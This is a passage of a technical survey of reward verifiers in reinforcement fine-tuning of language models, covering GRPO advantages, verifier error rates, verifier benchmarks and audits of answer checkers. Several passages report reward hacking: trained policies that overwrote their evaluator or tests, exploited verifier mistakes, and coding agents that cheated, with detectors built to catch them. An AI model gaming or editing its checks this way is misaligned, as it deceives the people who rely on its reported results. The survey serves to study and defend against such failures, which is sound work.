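# Benchmarks and control experiments for reward verifiers in reinforcement fine-tuning of language models

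## How reinforcement fine-tuning uses a verifier, and how a verifier can be wrong

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) fine-tunes a language model using rewards set by an automatic check of its output. The model being trained, called the policy, answers a problem. A verifier, which is a program or a second model, checks the answer, and the training algorithm makes accepted answers more likely. The term RLVR comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on an open recipe for the later stages of language-model training. *Tulu 3* started from reinforcement learning from human feedback, where a learned model of human preferences scores each response, and replaced that model with a verification function. A correct answer earned a fixed positive reward, now usually 1, and any other answer earned 0.

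The method needs no human grader, and developers expected hand-written checks to be hard to cheat. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) described rule-based validation as resistant to manipulation. In *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek-AI (2025) reported keeping neural reward models out of its reasoning training because such models had proved susceptible to reward hacking in large-scale runs. In reward hacking, a policy learns to collect reward without doing the task. But a rule-based verifier is software with faults of its own, and the policy trains on its wrong verdicts as well as its right ones. Researchers therefore test verifiers directly and run control experiments alongside training to find out how often wrong verdicts occur and whether they matter.

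### One training step

Much of this work uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced with scores from a learned reward model. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) divides a step into sampling, scoring, normalisation and update.

For each prompt, the trainer samples a group of G responses, called rollouts, from the current policy, and the verifier then gives each rollout a reward. DeepSeek-AI trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero by reinforcement learning without a preceding supervised stage. Each step used 32 questions with 16 rollouts each, or 512 responses, and the run lasted 10,400 steps. This produced more than five million scored responses, far too many to check by hand.

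Next the algorithm converts the rewards within each group into advantages:

A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

Here r_i is the reward of rollout i, and std is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The update makes a response more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. When the verifier gives a single verdict per response, every token receives the same advantage, including tokens in any faulty steps that precede an accepted answer. GRPO also clips the update to limit how much it can change the policy, and penalizes drift from a reference model.

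Suppose a group has four rollouts, of which the first and third are correct. A verifier that judges all four correctly gives the rewards 1, 0, 1, 0. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are 1, −1, 1, −1. The table shows what happens when the verifier errs.

| What the verifier does | Rewards | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges all four correctly | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1, −1, 1, −1 |
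| Accepts the wrong second response | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.75 | 0.43 | 0.58, 0.58, 0.58, −1.73 |
| Rejects the correct third response | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25 | 0.43 | 1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |
| Accepts both wrong responses | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.00 | 0 | no update |

One flipped verdict changes all four advantages. This follows from a property that the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) stresses: a GRPO advantage measures only how a response compares with its peers on the same prompt. In the second row the wrong response moves from −1 to 0.58, the two correct responses lose some of their credit, and the remaining wrong response takes a heavier penalty than before. (The exact values assume a standard deviation that divides by G. Dividing by G − 1 would turn the first row into 0.87 and −0.87. *OR Else* (2026) notes this dependence on convention, as well as the small constant that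 implementations add to the denominator to prevent division by zero.)

An identity that Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove makes the effect of a flip easier to see. When rewards are 0 or 1 and k of the G rollouts receive a 1, the update for that prompt, leaving aside clipping and the drift penalty, equals

σ × (average gradient of the rewarded rollouts − average gradient of the unrewarded rollouts), with σ = √(k(G − k)) / G.

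Each gradient is the direction in parameter space that makes one response more probable. Bay and Yearick describe rollouts as correct or incorrect, but the algebra uses only the verdicts, so it also holds for a verifier that errs. In the example, flipping one verdict lowers σ only slightly, from 0.50 to 0.43. The larger change is that a wrong response switches sides in the subtraction, so the policy now moves towards an average of two correct responses and a wrong one.

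When all the verdicts in a group agree, σ is 0 and the prompt contributes nothing to learning. From the recorded solve rates of 215,608 problems in the Big-Math dataset, Bay and Yearick calculated that 44% of groups would be unanimous at the common group size of eight. A single wrong verdict can therefore create or remove a prompt's entire learning signal. If all four rollouts in a group are wrong, correct verdicts produce no update, but one mistaken acceptance gives a wrong response an advantage of 1.73. On a hard prompt with only one correct rollout, mistakenly rejecting that rollout leaves no signal.

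### Kinds of error and kinds of verifier

A false positive is a wrong response that the verifier accepts, and the false-positive rate is the share of wrong responses it accepts. A false negative is a correct response that the verifier rejects, and the false-negative rate is the share of correct responses it rejects. Rad and colleagues combine the two rates into one number, Youden's index, by subtracting both from 1.

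These definitions assume a better judge of correctness than the verifier being tested. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, define the oracle reward as the average reward that a hypothetical ground-truth verifier, which never errs, would give the policy's outputs. They could compute it exactly because they trained on arithmetic. In other domains, researchers need a substitute. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, used judgements from OpenAI's GPT-4o after checking a sample of its labels against human ones. What counts as correct also depends on what the designer wants. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies, point out that if the aim is valid reasoning, a right answer reached through flawed steps is a false positive, however reliably the verifier compares final answers.

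Gupta and Joshi divide verifiers into three families. Answer checkers, the standard choice in mathematics, extract the final answer from a response, normalise its notation and compare it with a reference. Their typical mistake is a false negative, in which they reject a correct answer because it is written in an unexpected form. Huang and colleagues give the example of a response of "3 hours" when the reference is "180 minutes", which a checker will reject if its rules do not convert units.

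Execution-based checkers run the response. For code, they usually use unit tests, which call the program on chosen inputs and compare the outputs with expected values. For formal mathematics, they use a proof checker. Unit tests can give a false positive by passing an incorrect program. For example, if the task is to write a function that returns the larger of two numbers, and every test puts the larger number second, a program that always returns its second argument will pass. Rad and colleagues expect tests to cover less of what a correct program must do as problems get harder.

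Model-based verifiers are language models that judge responses, using either a general prompt or special training. They can recognise equivalent answers that nobody wrote a rule for, which makes them attractive for free-form answers. They also make mistakes that a string comparison would not. Gupta and Joshi cite experiments in which language-model judges approved a response that was just a single colon.

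Gupta and Joshi read the studies as showing that whether a checker tends to wrongly accept or wrongly reject answers depends on what it actually tests and who built it. They think it is too simple to say that rules err by rejecting while tests and judges err by accepting, and they cite test suites written by language models that mostly rejected valid programs.

### Where error enters

The comparison between answer and reference is only one of the places where a verdict can go wrong. Gupta and Joshi locate four.

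The reference answer may be wrong or incomplete. If the answer key has 14 where the true answer is 15, a correct response earns 0 and a response of 14 earns 1. Improving the comparison program cannot fix this, and the verifier grades every rollout for that prompt against the same wrong answer.

Next, the verifier extracts the answer from the response. For GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the *Tulu 3* verifier took the last number in the response as the answer. This rule would mark a response wrong if it gave the right total and then said it had checked the sum in 2 ways. The extraction method can matter a good deal. On the MATH benchmark of competition problems, *Tulu 3* reports that replacing one fixed answer format with a scheme of three alternatives raised reported scores by up to 10 points. That figure comes from evaluating models and doesn't directly measure how much a stricter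 extractor would have harmed training.

The check itself, whether a set of rules, a test suite or a judge, can also be wrong. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, examined a checker that allowed a relative error of one part in ten thousand. This tolerance is reasonable for rounded decimals, but the checker also applied it to whole numbers. It therefore accepted 10,001 when the reference was 10,000, though it would have rejected 101 for 100.

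The last way a verifier can go wrong is through the policy's access to the checking environment. A policy that writes and runs code may be able to edit the tests or the program that reports their result. Gupta and Joshi describe experiments in which the policy could overwrite its evaluator, and some of the trained models learned to do so. The other three kinds of fault are present before training starts, so an auditor can look for them in the answer key and the code. With this kind, the verifier may work correctly until the policy changes it, and an audit on stored responses will miss the problem unless one of them already contains the attack.

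### Three questions about a verifier

Research on verifiers covers several questions that need different evidence. The most direct is whether the verdicts are right, which can be tested by comparing them with better judgements of the same responses. Because Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model, had written its verifiers, *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) checked them on 177 outputs sampled from the trained models, 101 accepted and 76 rejected. One author judged the outputs independently, and the team traced no case to an incorrect verifier. This is useful evidence because it comes from the policy's real outputs, but the sample is small and the only judge was a member of the team. Even if all 101 accepted outputs were sound, the usual 95% upper bound on the share of accepted outputs that are wrong would be about 3%.

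Finding out whether training on the verdicts helps requires a separate test of the trained policy, on problems outside the training set and with a check that the experimenter trusts. In the *Tulu 3* experiments, RLVR raised the 8-billion-parameter model's GSM8K score from 84.3 to 87.6, but its average over all benchmarks rose only from 64.4 to 64.8. The 70-billion-parameter model stayed at 93.5 on GSM8K, probably because it had little room to improve. Training can thus fail to improve a model even when the verifier is sound, and may still bring some improvement when the verifier is imperfect.

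The hardest question is whether the reward caused a model's improvement. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, but this comparison alone cannot show how much of the gain depended on the verifier's verdicts being informative. Measuring that requires a second run that differs only in the reward, for instance one with rewards assigned at random.

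Papers often show a curve of training reward going up, and it is easy to take this for an answer to all three questions. The definitions above show why it answers none. Let a be the share of the policy's responses that are correct, which is the oracle reward. With 0-or-1 rewards, the average training reward is then

a × (1 − false-negative rate) + (1 − a) × false-positive rate.

If a policy is right half the time and its verifier rejects 20% of correct responses and accepts no wrong ones, the training reward is 0.40. The reward rises to 0.50 if accuracy rises to 62.5%. It also rises to 0.50 if accuracy stays the same but the policy learns to use notation the verifier can read, or finds a trick that gets 20% of its wrong answers accepted. The reward curve looks the same in all three cases. Adding other components to the reward makes the curve even harder to interpret. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reward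 gave equal weight to accuracy and formatting, so a policy could have raised the total just by learning where to put its tags.

In theory, reward can rise during training even when the verifier is flawed, so the reward curve may not reveal the flaw. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, shows in an idealised analysis that GRPO with binary rewards raises the probability of earning the reward above that of the reference model. Gupta and Joshi conclude that GRPO amplifies whatever the verifier accepts, including false positives.

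Egashira and colleagues deliberately produced a case of this. They trained two small open models, with 1.7 and 7 billion parameters, to add decimal numbers, using a verifier that also accepted wrong answers sufficiently close to the right one. By about step 50, the false-positive rate had risen to nearly 1. Almost every rollout then received the reward, so the algorithm had little contrast to learn from, and the oracle reward stalled below the level reached by training on correct verdicts. Because the task is artificial and the models are small, the experiment doesn't show how often this happens in practice. It does show that a policy can stop improving while its training reward is nearly perfect. The researchers could see the stall only because they were also tracking the oracle reward.

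## Benchmarks that compare verifiers with labelled verdicts

Researchers can test a verifier's accuracy without training a policy. They collect questions with reference answers, gather responses from several language models, and ask people to label each response correct or incorrect. Then they run the verifier on the same responses and count how often its verdict matches the label. This is a static audit, because the responses stay fixed and no policy learns from the verifier's mistakes.

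Each item consists of a question, a reference answer, a response and a label. The verifier receives everything except the label. Its accuracy is the share of items on which it accepts a response labelled correct or rejects one labelled incorrect. If the verifier produces a score between 0 and 1, the tester has to choose the minimum score for accepting a response.

### Absolute verdicts and preferences

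Earlier benchmarks for reward models tested how well they rank responses, rather than whether they give the correct verdict on each one. Lambert and colleagues built RewardBench for the preference models used in reinforcement learning from human feedback. It consists of pairs of responses to the same prompt, and a reward model gets a pair right when it scores the better response above the worse one.

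A model can rank pairs of responses well and still be a poor verifier. If it scores a correct response at 0.9 and a wrong one at 0.8, it has ranked the pair correctly. But if training gives a reward of 1 for any score above 0.5, both responses earn the same reward, and GRPO does not favour the correct one. *VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) therefore has the verifier judge one response at a time against a reference answer.

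They also tested ordinary reward models, which are not given a reference answer, by presenting the items as pairs of one correct and one wrong response. Guessing would score 50%. A reward model that scored 93.33% on RewardBench picked the correct response only 63.48% of the time, while a more specialised one that scored 82.11% on RewardBench picked it 78.00% of the time. A good preference score was therefore a poor guide to how well a model could recognise correct answers.

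Prompted judges also depend heavily on the reference answer. When Yan and colleagues removed it, the accuracy of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, fell from 95.80% to 78.90%. Without a reference, the judge has to work out whether the response is right instead of mostly comparing two answers. A high score on a benchmark that supplies reference answers is therefore weak evidence of how well the judge would perform on tasks without them.

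### How three teams built their benchmarks

Two benchmarks are called VerifyBench. The one by Yan and colleagues covers general, logical and mathematical reasoning, with questions from 41 sources. The one by Li, Li and colleagues (2026) covers mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology, with problems from university courses and academic competitions. *CompassVerifier* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents a third benchmark, VerifierBench, which draws on 15 datasets, along with a family of trained verifiers.

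For the standard version of their benchmark, Yan and colleagues had 22 models answer 8,000 questions. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, provisionally labelled the 176,000 responses. For each question, the team kept two responses labelled correct and two labelled incorrect, and human annotators checked all four. The final set has 1,000 questions, each with one correct and one incorrect response. Their answers are divided equally among numbers, mathematical expressions, multiple choice and short text.

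The hard version, VerifyBench-Hard, starts from about 1.45 million responses by 18 open models. Yan and colleagues had five strong language models judge the responses and looked for those on which the judges split three to two. They sent 2,000 of these to annotators and kept 1,000 after removing unsuitable ones. Of the 1,000, 291 are correct and 709 are wrong, an imbalance they attribute to a tendency of larger models to accept wrong answers.

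Liu and colleagues also filtered responses by disagreement between judges. They began with 1,325,293 responses from more than 50 models and had three Qwen2.5 models of different sizes judge them. On three mathematics datasets they added Math-Verify, an open-source program that compares answers by rules. They discarded the responses on which these judges agreed, then had DeepSeek-V3 judge the rest with several different prompts. Responses on which its verdicts agreed went into a training set. Human annotators labelled those still in dispute, and most of the valuable ones went into the test set.

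Li and colleagues took one response per question from a single reasoning model, Alibaba's QwQ-32B, without selecting for disagreement. The responses average 4,553 tokens and often revisit intermediate results, so a verifier that reads the whole response has to identify which answer is final.

| Benchmark | Test items | Source of responses | Share labelled correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| VerifyBench | 2,000 | 22 open and proprietary models | 50% |
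| VerifyBench-Hard | 1,000 | 18 open models, after a three-to-two split among judges | 29% |
| VerifyBench (four sciences) | 3,989 | QwQ-32B only | 45% |
| VerifierBench | Subset of 1.3 million collected responses | More than 50 models, after two rounds of filtering | About 37% |

(The last percentage follows from the proportions that Liu and colleagues report: about four correct responses to every six incorrect ones, with a further 7% that they call invalid.)

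### Good scores on ordinary items, scattered scores on hard ones

Many language models do well on the standard VerifyBench with only a prompt. GPT-4o-mini reaches 92.85%, and gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, scores highest at 95.85%. Small models are much less reliable. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct gets 60.95%, not far above guessing. Math-Verify checks mathematical notation and is not designed to compare short text. It scores 85.60% on numbers but 51.60% on short text, and 66.95% overall.

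The table shows accuracy on the three test sets whose construction is easiest to compare. It includes xVerify, a family of small verifiers that Chen and colleagues trained to reproduce GPT-4o's judgements and released in 2025 with its own benchmark. The last row is a useless verifier that rejects everything.

| Verifier | VerifyBench | VerifyBench-Hard | VerifierBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 94.75% | 79.70% | 79.1% |
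| GPT-4o (two different releases) | 93.15% | 72.60% | 76.4% |
| CompassVerifier-32B | 92.55% | 87.90% | 90.8% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 92.35% | 62.40% | 66.6% |
| xVerify-8B-I | 91.95% | 83.10% | 80.8% |
| Math-Verify | 66.95% | 76.00% | not reported |
| Rejects every response | 50.0% | 70.9% | about 63% |

Five of the six real verifiers are within three points of each other on the standard set, but the same five are spread over more than 25 points on the hard one. Rankings also change between benchmarks. DeepSeek-V3 is ahead of CompassVerifier-32B on VerifyBench but almost 12 points behind it on VerifierBench. CompassVerifier has an advantage on VerifierBench because Liu and colleagues trained it on material from the same collection and filtering process. They kept the test items out of the training set, but the two share question types, response styles and labelling habits. On VerifyBench-Hard,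 which another team built, CompassVerifier-32B only ties with gpt-oss-120b.

Most responses in VerifyBench-Hard are wrong, which favours checkers that rarely accept anything. Rejecting every response would score 70.9%, higher than 12 of the 21 general language models that Yan and colleagues tested. Math-Verify, which is rule-based, scores higher than all but four of the 21. Yan and colleagues write that rules do worse than models on both versions of the benchmark, but on the hard version their table supports this only for the best models.

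The mistakes are often simple. Yan and colleagues found that judges rejected a correct list of values because it was in a different order from the reference, or rejected an equivalent expression because it was not simplified. GPT-4o's accuracy was 90.20% on expressions overall but 78.12% on equations. Liu and colleagues found that sequences were particularly difficult to verify. In their comparison by answer type, none of the other verifiers exceeded 40 on sequences in F1, a score out of 100 that combines the share of accepted responses that are correct with the share of correct responses that are accepted.

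Li and colleagues tested verifiers on either the extracted final answer or the full response, with an output limit of either 8 tokens or about 4,000. Models that reason before deciding often produced no usable verdict within 8 tokens. With the full response and the longer limit, the general model Qwen3-14B scored 91.11% and xVerify-8B-I scored 90.06%.

These two accuracies are close, but the verifiers make different mistakes. Qwen3-14B accepted 93.68% of correct responses and xVerify-8B-I accepted 85.47%. The gap was much wider in mathematics, at 80.11% against 55.80%. Li and colleagues do not report false-positive rates, but their mathematics percentages fit a set of 999 responses, 362 of them correct. If those are the counts, xVerify-8B-I accepted about 4% of wrong responses and Qwen3-14B about 12%. Someone choosing between them for training would need both error rates, which can't be read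 from overall accuracy.

### The share of correct responses changes what a score means

A weak verifier can score well on a benchmark if most of the responses are correct. The physics results from Li and colleagues are consistent with 876 of the 997 responses being correct. If so, a verifier that accepted every response would score about 88%, slightly more than the 86.66% they report for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

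A balanced benchmark removes this problem but can still mislead anyone who wants to use the verifier in training. A verifier with a true-positive rate of 0.95 (it accepts 95% of correct responses) and a false-positive rate of 0.05 scores 95% on a balanced benchmark. If a policy attempts hard problems and gets 5% of them right, 1,000 rollouts contain 50 correct responses and 950 wrong ones. The verifier accepts 47.5 of each on average, so half of all rewards go to wrong answers.

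In general, with a again standing for the policy's accuracy, the share of rewards that go to wrong responses is

(1 − a) × false-positive rate / [a × true-positive rate + (1 − a) × false-positive rate].

| Policy's accuracy | Verifier's accuracy | Rewards that go to wrong responses |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 5% |
| 20% | 95% | 17% |
| 5% | 95% | 50% |
| 1% | 95% | 84% |

The verifier's accuracy is 95% in every row because it errs equally often on correct and wrong responses. A tester who reported only accuracy would therefore miss the problem even if the benchmark had the same share of correct responses as the policy. Reporting the two error rates separately would expose it, because readers could then calculate the share of rewards that go to wrong answers for a policy with any success rate. With the error rates reconstructed from Li and colleagues' mathematics results, a policy that is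 right 5% of the time would get about 56% of its rewards for wrong answers under xVerify-8B-I and about 73% under Qwen3-14B.

Hard prompts also produce many groups in which every rollout is wrong, and any update from such a group comes from the verifier accepting a wrong rollout. If the verifier in the example makes its errors independently, it will accept at least one rollout in about 34% of all-wrong groups of eight.

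Training may still succeed when half the rewards are wrong, because a correct response is 19 times as likely to earn a reward as a wrong one. In a group that contains both, the correct response will usually get the higher reward. The calculation assumes that the benchmark's error rates carry over to the policy's responses, which may be optimistic if hard problems produce more convincing wrong answers.

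### What selection by disagreement does to the results

Choosing items on which judges disagree saves annotators from labelling thousands of easy cases, but it also partly determines those judges' scores. When five judges split three to two on a yes-or-no question, either two or three of them are right, so their average accuracy on a set of such items must fall between 40% and 60%, however accurate they are on other items.

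In Yan and colleagues' results, the five judges used to select VerifyBench-Hard average 60.6% on it, just above the top of that range. The small excess presumably comes from running the models again, since their verdicts can vary between runs. Qwen3-32B was one of the five judges and gpt-oss-120b was not. They score almost the same on the standard set (95.80% and 95.85%), but 71.80% and 87.90% on the hard set. Some of that 16-point gap may reflect a real difference in ability, but some must come from the selection, because the team searched for items that Qwen3-32B or the other four judges got wrong and did not do the same for gpt-oss-120b.

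VerifierBench has a similar bias. The three Qwen2.5 models used in its first filter average between 57% and 64%, but comparing them with verifiers not used in the filtering understates their performance.

Another problem is that if all five judges accept the same wrong answer, the item never reaches an annotator, because there is no disagreement. Such shared mistakes may be common. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which the errors of nine leading language-model judges overlapped so much that the panel was equivalent to about two independent votes. Shared mistakes are also among the errors that matter most for training, because replacing one judge with another would not remove them. To find them, a benchmark would need some items that people had labelled whether or not the judges agreed. The standard VerifyBench is closer to this, since its team chose items by provisional label and answer type.

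### Labels, disputed answers and old responses

Every benchmark score depends on the human labels being right. Yan and colleagues had at least two people label each item, and one of two doctoral students settled disagreements. The four main annotators were students or recent graduates with five months to a year of research experience in language-model reasoning. On the standard set, they could see provisional labels from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct while labelling, which may have biased them towards its verdicts. They evidently overruled it often, because it scores only 83.25% on the finished benchmark. The team hid the provisional labels on the hard set.

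Li and colleagues used two annotators and a reviewer for each item, and reported agreement scores of 0.88 to 0.92. If these are simple proportions, the annotators disagreed on roughly one item in ten, which is about the error rate of the best verifiers. The reviewed labels should be more accurate than any one annotator's, but a difference of about one point between two verifiers near 91% could still come from errors in the labels.

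Some of the published results also appear inconsistent. Li and colleagues describe around 1,000 biology questions, but their biology accuracies of 86.75%, 89.56% and 89.96% fit 216, 223 and 224 correct verdicts out of 249. Several of their overall accuracies also fit this smaller count. The recall figures of the smallest and largest xVerify models swap places between two of Li and colleagues' tables while the accuracies barely change, so one table probably has them reversed. Yan and colleagues give 72.4% as the best result on VerifyBench-Hard in their text, but the highest result in their table is 87.90%.

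People can also disagree about what counts as a correct answer. Yan and colleagues prompt judges to ignore details such as units, while Li and colleagues instruct annotators to pay attention to units in mathematics and physics. If the reference is "5 metres", a response of "5" could be correct under one rule and wrong under the other, although both benchmarks have the same name. Liu and colleagues note that an equivalent formula is normally acceptable but should fail if the question asked for a simplified expression.

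Both teams left out many difficult cases, including proofs and open-ended questions. Yan and colleagues also dropped any item that an annotator marked as unsuitable, and Liu and colleagues dropped numerical answers for which the acceptable margin of error was unclear. These exclusions make the labels more reliable, but the training data may still include such questions, and the verifier has to judge them. Its accuracy is then likely to be higher on the benchmark than on the training data.

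Liu and colleagues used a third label, "invalid", for responses that break off, repeat themselves or refuse to answer, and for questions with faulty reference answers. They found that general models were particularly bad at recognising repetition and truncation, and argued that such responses should be treated separately because a policy could exploit them. However, in their main results they count every invalid item as incorrect, which makes comparison with other verifiers easier but hides how each verifier handles these items.

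A verifier's score also depends on its prompt. When Liu and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct on the hard VerifyBench items, it scored 78.5% with their prompt and under 64% with the benchmark's own prompt. xVerify stopped giving usable verdicts when they replaced the prompt it had been trained on. A benchmark result therefore applies to a model with a particular prompt, just as a Math-Verify result applies to one version and configuration of the program.

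The responses in a benchmark become outdated sooner than the questions. The largest sources of responses in VerifyBench-Hard include Gemma 3 1B, Qwen2.5-7B and DeepSeekMath 7B, all small models from 2024 or early 2025, and the responses in Li and colleagues' benchmark reflect the habits of one model. Newer policies write differently and make different mistakes. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which a verifier without reference answers correctly rejected 68% of wrong responses from weak models but only 17% from strong ones. Reference answers should reduce this effect, but it is uncertain by how much.

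Even recent responses would leave out an important kind of error, the tricks a model might learn when it is trained for reward from the verifier under test. None of the models behind these benchmarks was trained this way. Yan and colleagues list the failure to identify reward hacking as a limitation of their work.

### Rubrics and coding agents

Labelled tests also exist for tasks without a short reference answer. In rubric grading, a judge decides whether a response meets each item on a list of criteria. RubricEval, a 2026 benchmark by Pan and colleagues, tests these decisions one criterion at a time. Gupta and Joshi report that on its harder disputed items, the balanced accuracy of 18 judges ranged from 55.65% to 84.81%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the true-positive and true-negative rates, so a judge that always accepts or always rejects gets 50% whatever the mix of labels. This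 avoids the inflated scores that a benchmark with uneven labels can produce, but it still combines the two error rates, which the base-rate calculation needs separately.

The labels are sometimes model judgements as well. Gupta and Joshi cite a comparison of a weak rubric judge with a panel of leading models. The weak judge wrongly accepted 10.3% of the time on medical criteria and 19.8% on science criteria, and wrongly rejected 6.8% and 4.4% of the time, respectively. These figures measure disagreement with the panel, so any mistake the judge and the panel share counts as a correct verdict.

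For code, Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026) built a benchmark of synthetic cases in which a coding agent cheats instead of doing its task. The detector must judge whether the agent cheated. According to Gupta and Joshi, a language-model detector's average F1 rose from 0.45 to 0.63 when it could compare ten of the agent's runs, but stayed between 0 and 0.4 on cheats that require understanding what the code means. Because the cheats are synthetic, the results show which known tricks a detector can recognise but are weaker evidence about tricks that a policy might discover for itself.

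### Do better scores lead to better training?

Yan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with GRPO on a mathematics dataset, using a different verifier for each run, and tested each trained model on three other sets of mathematics problems. One verifier was Math-Verify. The other four were language models, whose accuracies on the standard VerifyBench were 60.95% for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, 81.10% for Qwen3-1.7B, 92.00% for Qwen3-4B and 94.80% for gpt-oss-20b.

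The two most accurate judges produced clear gains, and Yan and colleagues write that weaker ones may even make the policy worse. Gupta and Joshi put the result more strongly, saying that judges with accuracy at or below 81% pushed the policy below its starting point, while those at or above 92% improved it. This is good evidence that a very inaccurate judge can do harm, but it doesn't establish a safe threshold, because there are only two judges on each side and none between 81% and 92%. The judges also differ in size and family, and accuracy alone doesn't show whether the poor ones did damage by accepting wrong answers or by rejecting correct ones.

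A second experiment supports the same conclusion. Yan and colleagues generated 64 solutions to each mathematics problem in a set, filtered them with different verifiers, and fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on those that passed. Data filtered by gpt-oss-20b gave better results than data filtered by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which scores 73.05% on VerifyBench. In this experiment, the model being trained could not adapt to the verifier, because another model had generated all the solutions before training began.

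A large difference in benchmark accuracy between verifiers may matter much less when the policy can adapt to the verifier. Gupta and Joshi report that xVerify is far more accurate than Math-Verify at classifying responses, yet improved the trained policy by only 0.8 points when it replaced Math-Verify as the source of rewards. The likely reason, according to the study, is that policies trained with Math-Verify learned to put their final answers in the box that the program looks for. A benchmark would still count Math-Verify's rejections of correct but unboxed answers as errors, even though the trained policies had largely stopped producing such answers.

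Liu and colleagues found a more noticeable advantage for model-based verifiers. They trained policies with GRPO on a mathematics dataset and report better results with CompassVerifier than with Math-Verify, general language models or other trained verifiers. Yan and colleagues used a different training set-up, so the two findings do not directly contradict each other. A more accurate verifier probably helps less when the policy can learn to avoid many of the weaker verifier's mistakes by changing its answer format. Both experiments used mathematics problems and open models, and neither settles how well benchmark accuracy predicts training results for larger models or other subjects.

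## Tests whose correct verdict is known by construction

Labelled benchmarks need people to decide whether each response is right, and people disagree or make mistakes. A tester can avoid human labelling by deriving the test response from the reference answer. If the reference is 1/3 and the tester rewrites it as 12/36, the two are equal, so a verifier that rejects 12/36 has produced a false negative. If the tester changes 1/3 to 1/4, a verifier that accepts the result has produced a false positive.

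This is a form of metamorphic testing, a software engineering method that changes an input in a known way and checks whether the change has the expected effect on the output. Researchers have tested language models this way by altering prompts without changing their meaning, and Xin applied the method to verifiers. A program generates the cases, so a large audit takes little manual work.

The method tests only whether the verifier correctly compares an answer with the reference. If the reference is wrong, a verifier can pass every test and still reward the wrong answer.

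### An audit of four answer checkers

Xin used 4,990 distinct reference answers, most of them from GSM8K, MATH and the Big-Math dataset. The other 2,000 were synthetic, because sets and intervals were too rare in the real data to test properly. Xin applied 43 transformations to these answers, in 14 groups such as whitespace and punctuation, fractions, square roots and sets. Some transformations preserve the meaning, others change it, and for a third class, such as adding a unit or the words "The answer is", the right verdict depends on what the checker's designer intended.

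Two of the four checkers were configurations of Math-Verify. The default extracts LaTeX, the notation models usually use for mathematics, and the other extracts only plain expressions. The third checker was a string normaliser from the DeepSeekMath line of software, which standardises notation before comparing answers. The fourth was a cascade that tries an exact match, then a numerical comparison, then symbolic algebra. Together they produced 307,420 verdicts.

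A checker not designed to handle sets is arguably not faulty if it rejects one. Xin therefore made a contract matrix, a table of which groups of rewrites each checker is meant to handle, and scored each checker only on those. The last column below instead gives the acceptance rate over all 31,266 meaning-preserving rewrites. For the first and last rows, this rate is calculated using the rejection rates Xin reports for rewrites outside each checker's contract.

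| Checker | Rewrites within its contract | Accepted | Accepted, of all 31,266 |
|---|---|---|---|
| String normaliser | 28,570 | 95.2% | about 87% |
| Cascade | 31,266 | 87.3% | 87.3% |
| Math-Verify, LaTeX (default) | 31,266 | 79.9% | 79.9% |
| Math-Verify, plain expressions | 22,953 | 53.8% | about 42% |

Xin says the checkers range from 53.8% to 95.2% on identical inputs, but the contract matrix gives them different sets of rewrites. On the same rewrites, the range is about as wide, but the string normaliser no longer leads. It also falls just behind the cascade, 87.8% against 88.3%, when Xin leaves out the synthetic answers. The large differences between checkers are therefore reliable, but the order of the top two depends on which rewrites and answers are tested.

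The two Math-Verify configurations disagreed on 49.9% of the rewrites, although nearly half or more of these disagreements were in groups that the plain-expression configuration is not meant to handle. One configuration accepted 75.1% of answers in a box, a common format in mathematical training, and the other accepted 8.0%. If a paper says only that it used Math-Verify, without giving the configuration, readers cannot tell which answers earned a reward.

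### Rejections and crashes

A checker can also fail by crashing or running out of time. Xin gave each comparison five seconds and recorded these failures separately. Coverage is the share of inputs on which a checker returns any verdict:

coverage = (acceptances + rejections) / all inputs.

The cascade returned a verdict on 87.3% of the equivalent rewrites and accepted all of those. It never returned a verdict on unreduced fractions such as 12/36, which made up 52% of its failures. Math-Verify always returned a verdict, so all its failures were rejections. If the training code turns a crash into a reward of 0, the policy loses the same reward from either kind of failure. But fixing the cascade requires a better parser, while fixing Math-Verify requires changing how it compares or extracts answers.

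Coverage matters even more in tests with wrong answers. If a checker crashes on every wrong answer, counting the crashes as rejections would give it a false-positive rate of zero. In such cases, Xin reports the rate as unavailable.

### Stray full stops and large numbers

Whitespace and punctuation caused 93.0% of the failures in Math-Verify's default configuration. For example, it accepted one half written as a LaTeX fraction but rejected the same fraction followed by a full stop. Xin concludes that most of the problem is careless string handling, which is easier to fix than the parsing of difficult notation that people had blamed.

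The 93.0% figure depends heavily on the choice of tests, however. About half of the rewrites given to this configuration changed only whitespace or punctuation, while 2% involved sets. It wrongly rejected the two kinds at nearly the same rate, 37.2% and 37.5% respectively. Fixing how it handles punctuation would still probably help more in practice, because any answer can end in a full stop and few answers are sets.

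The wrong answers exposed the cascade's loose tolerance for whole numbers, mentioned earlier, which an average would hide. The cascade accepts a number x for a reference r when

|x − r| / |r| ≤ 0.0001.

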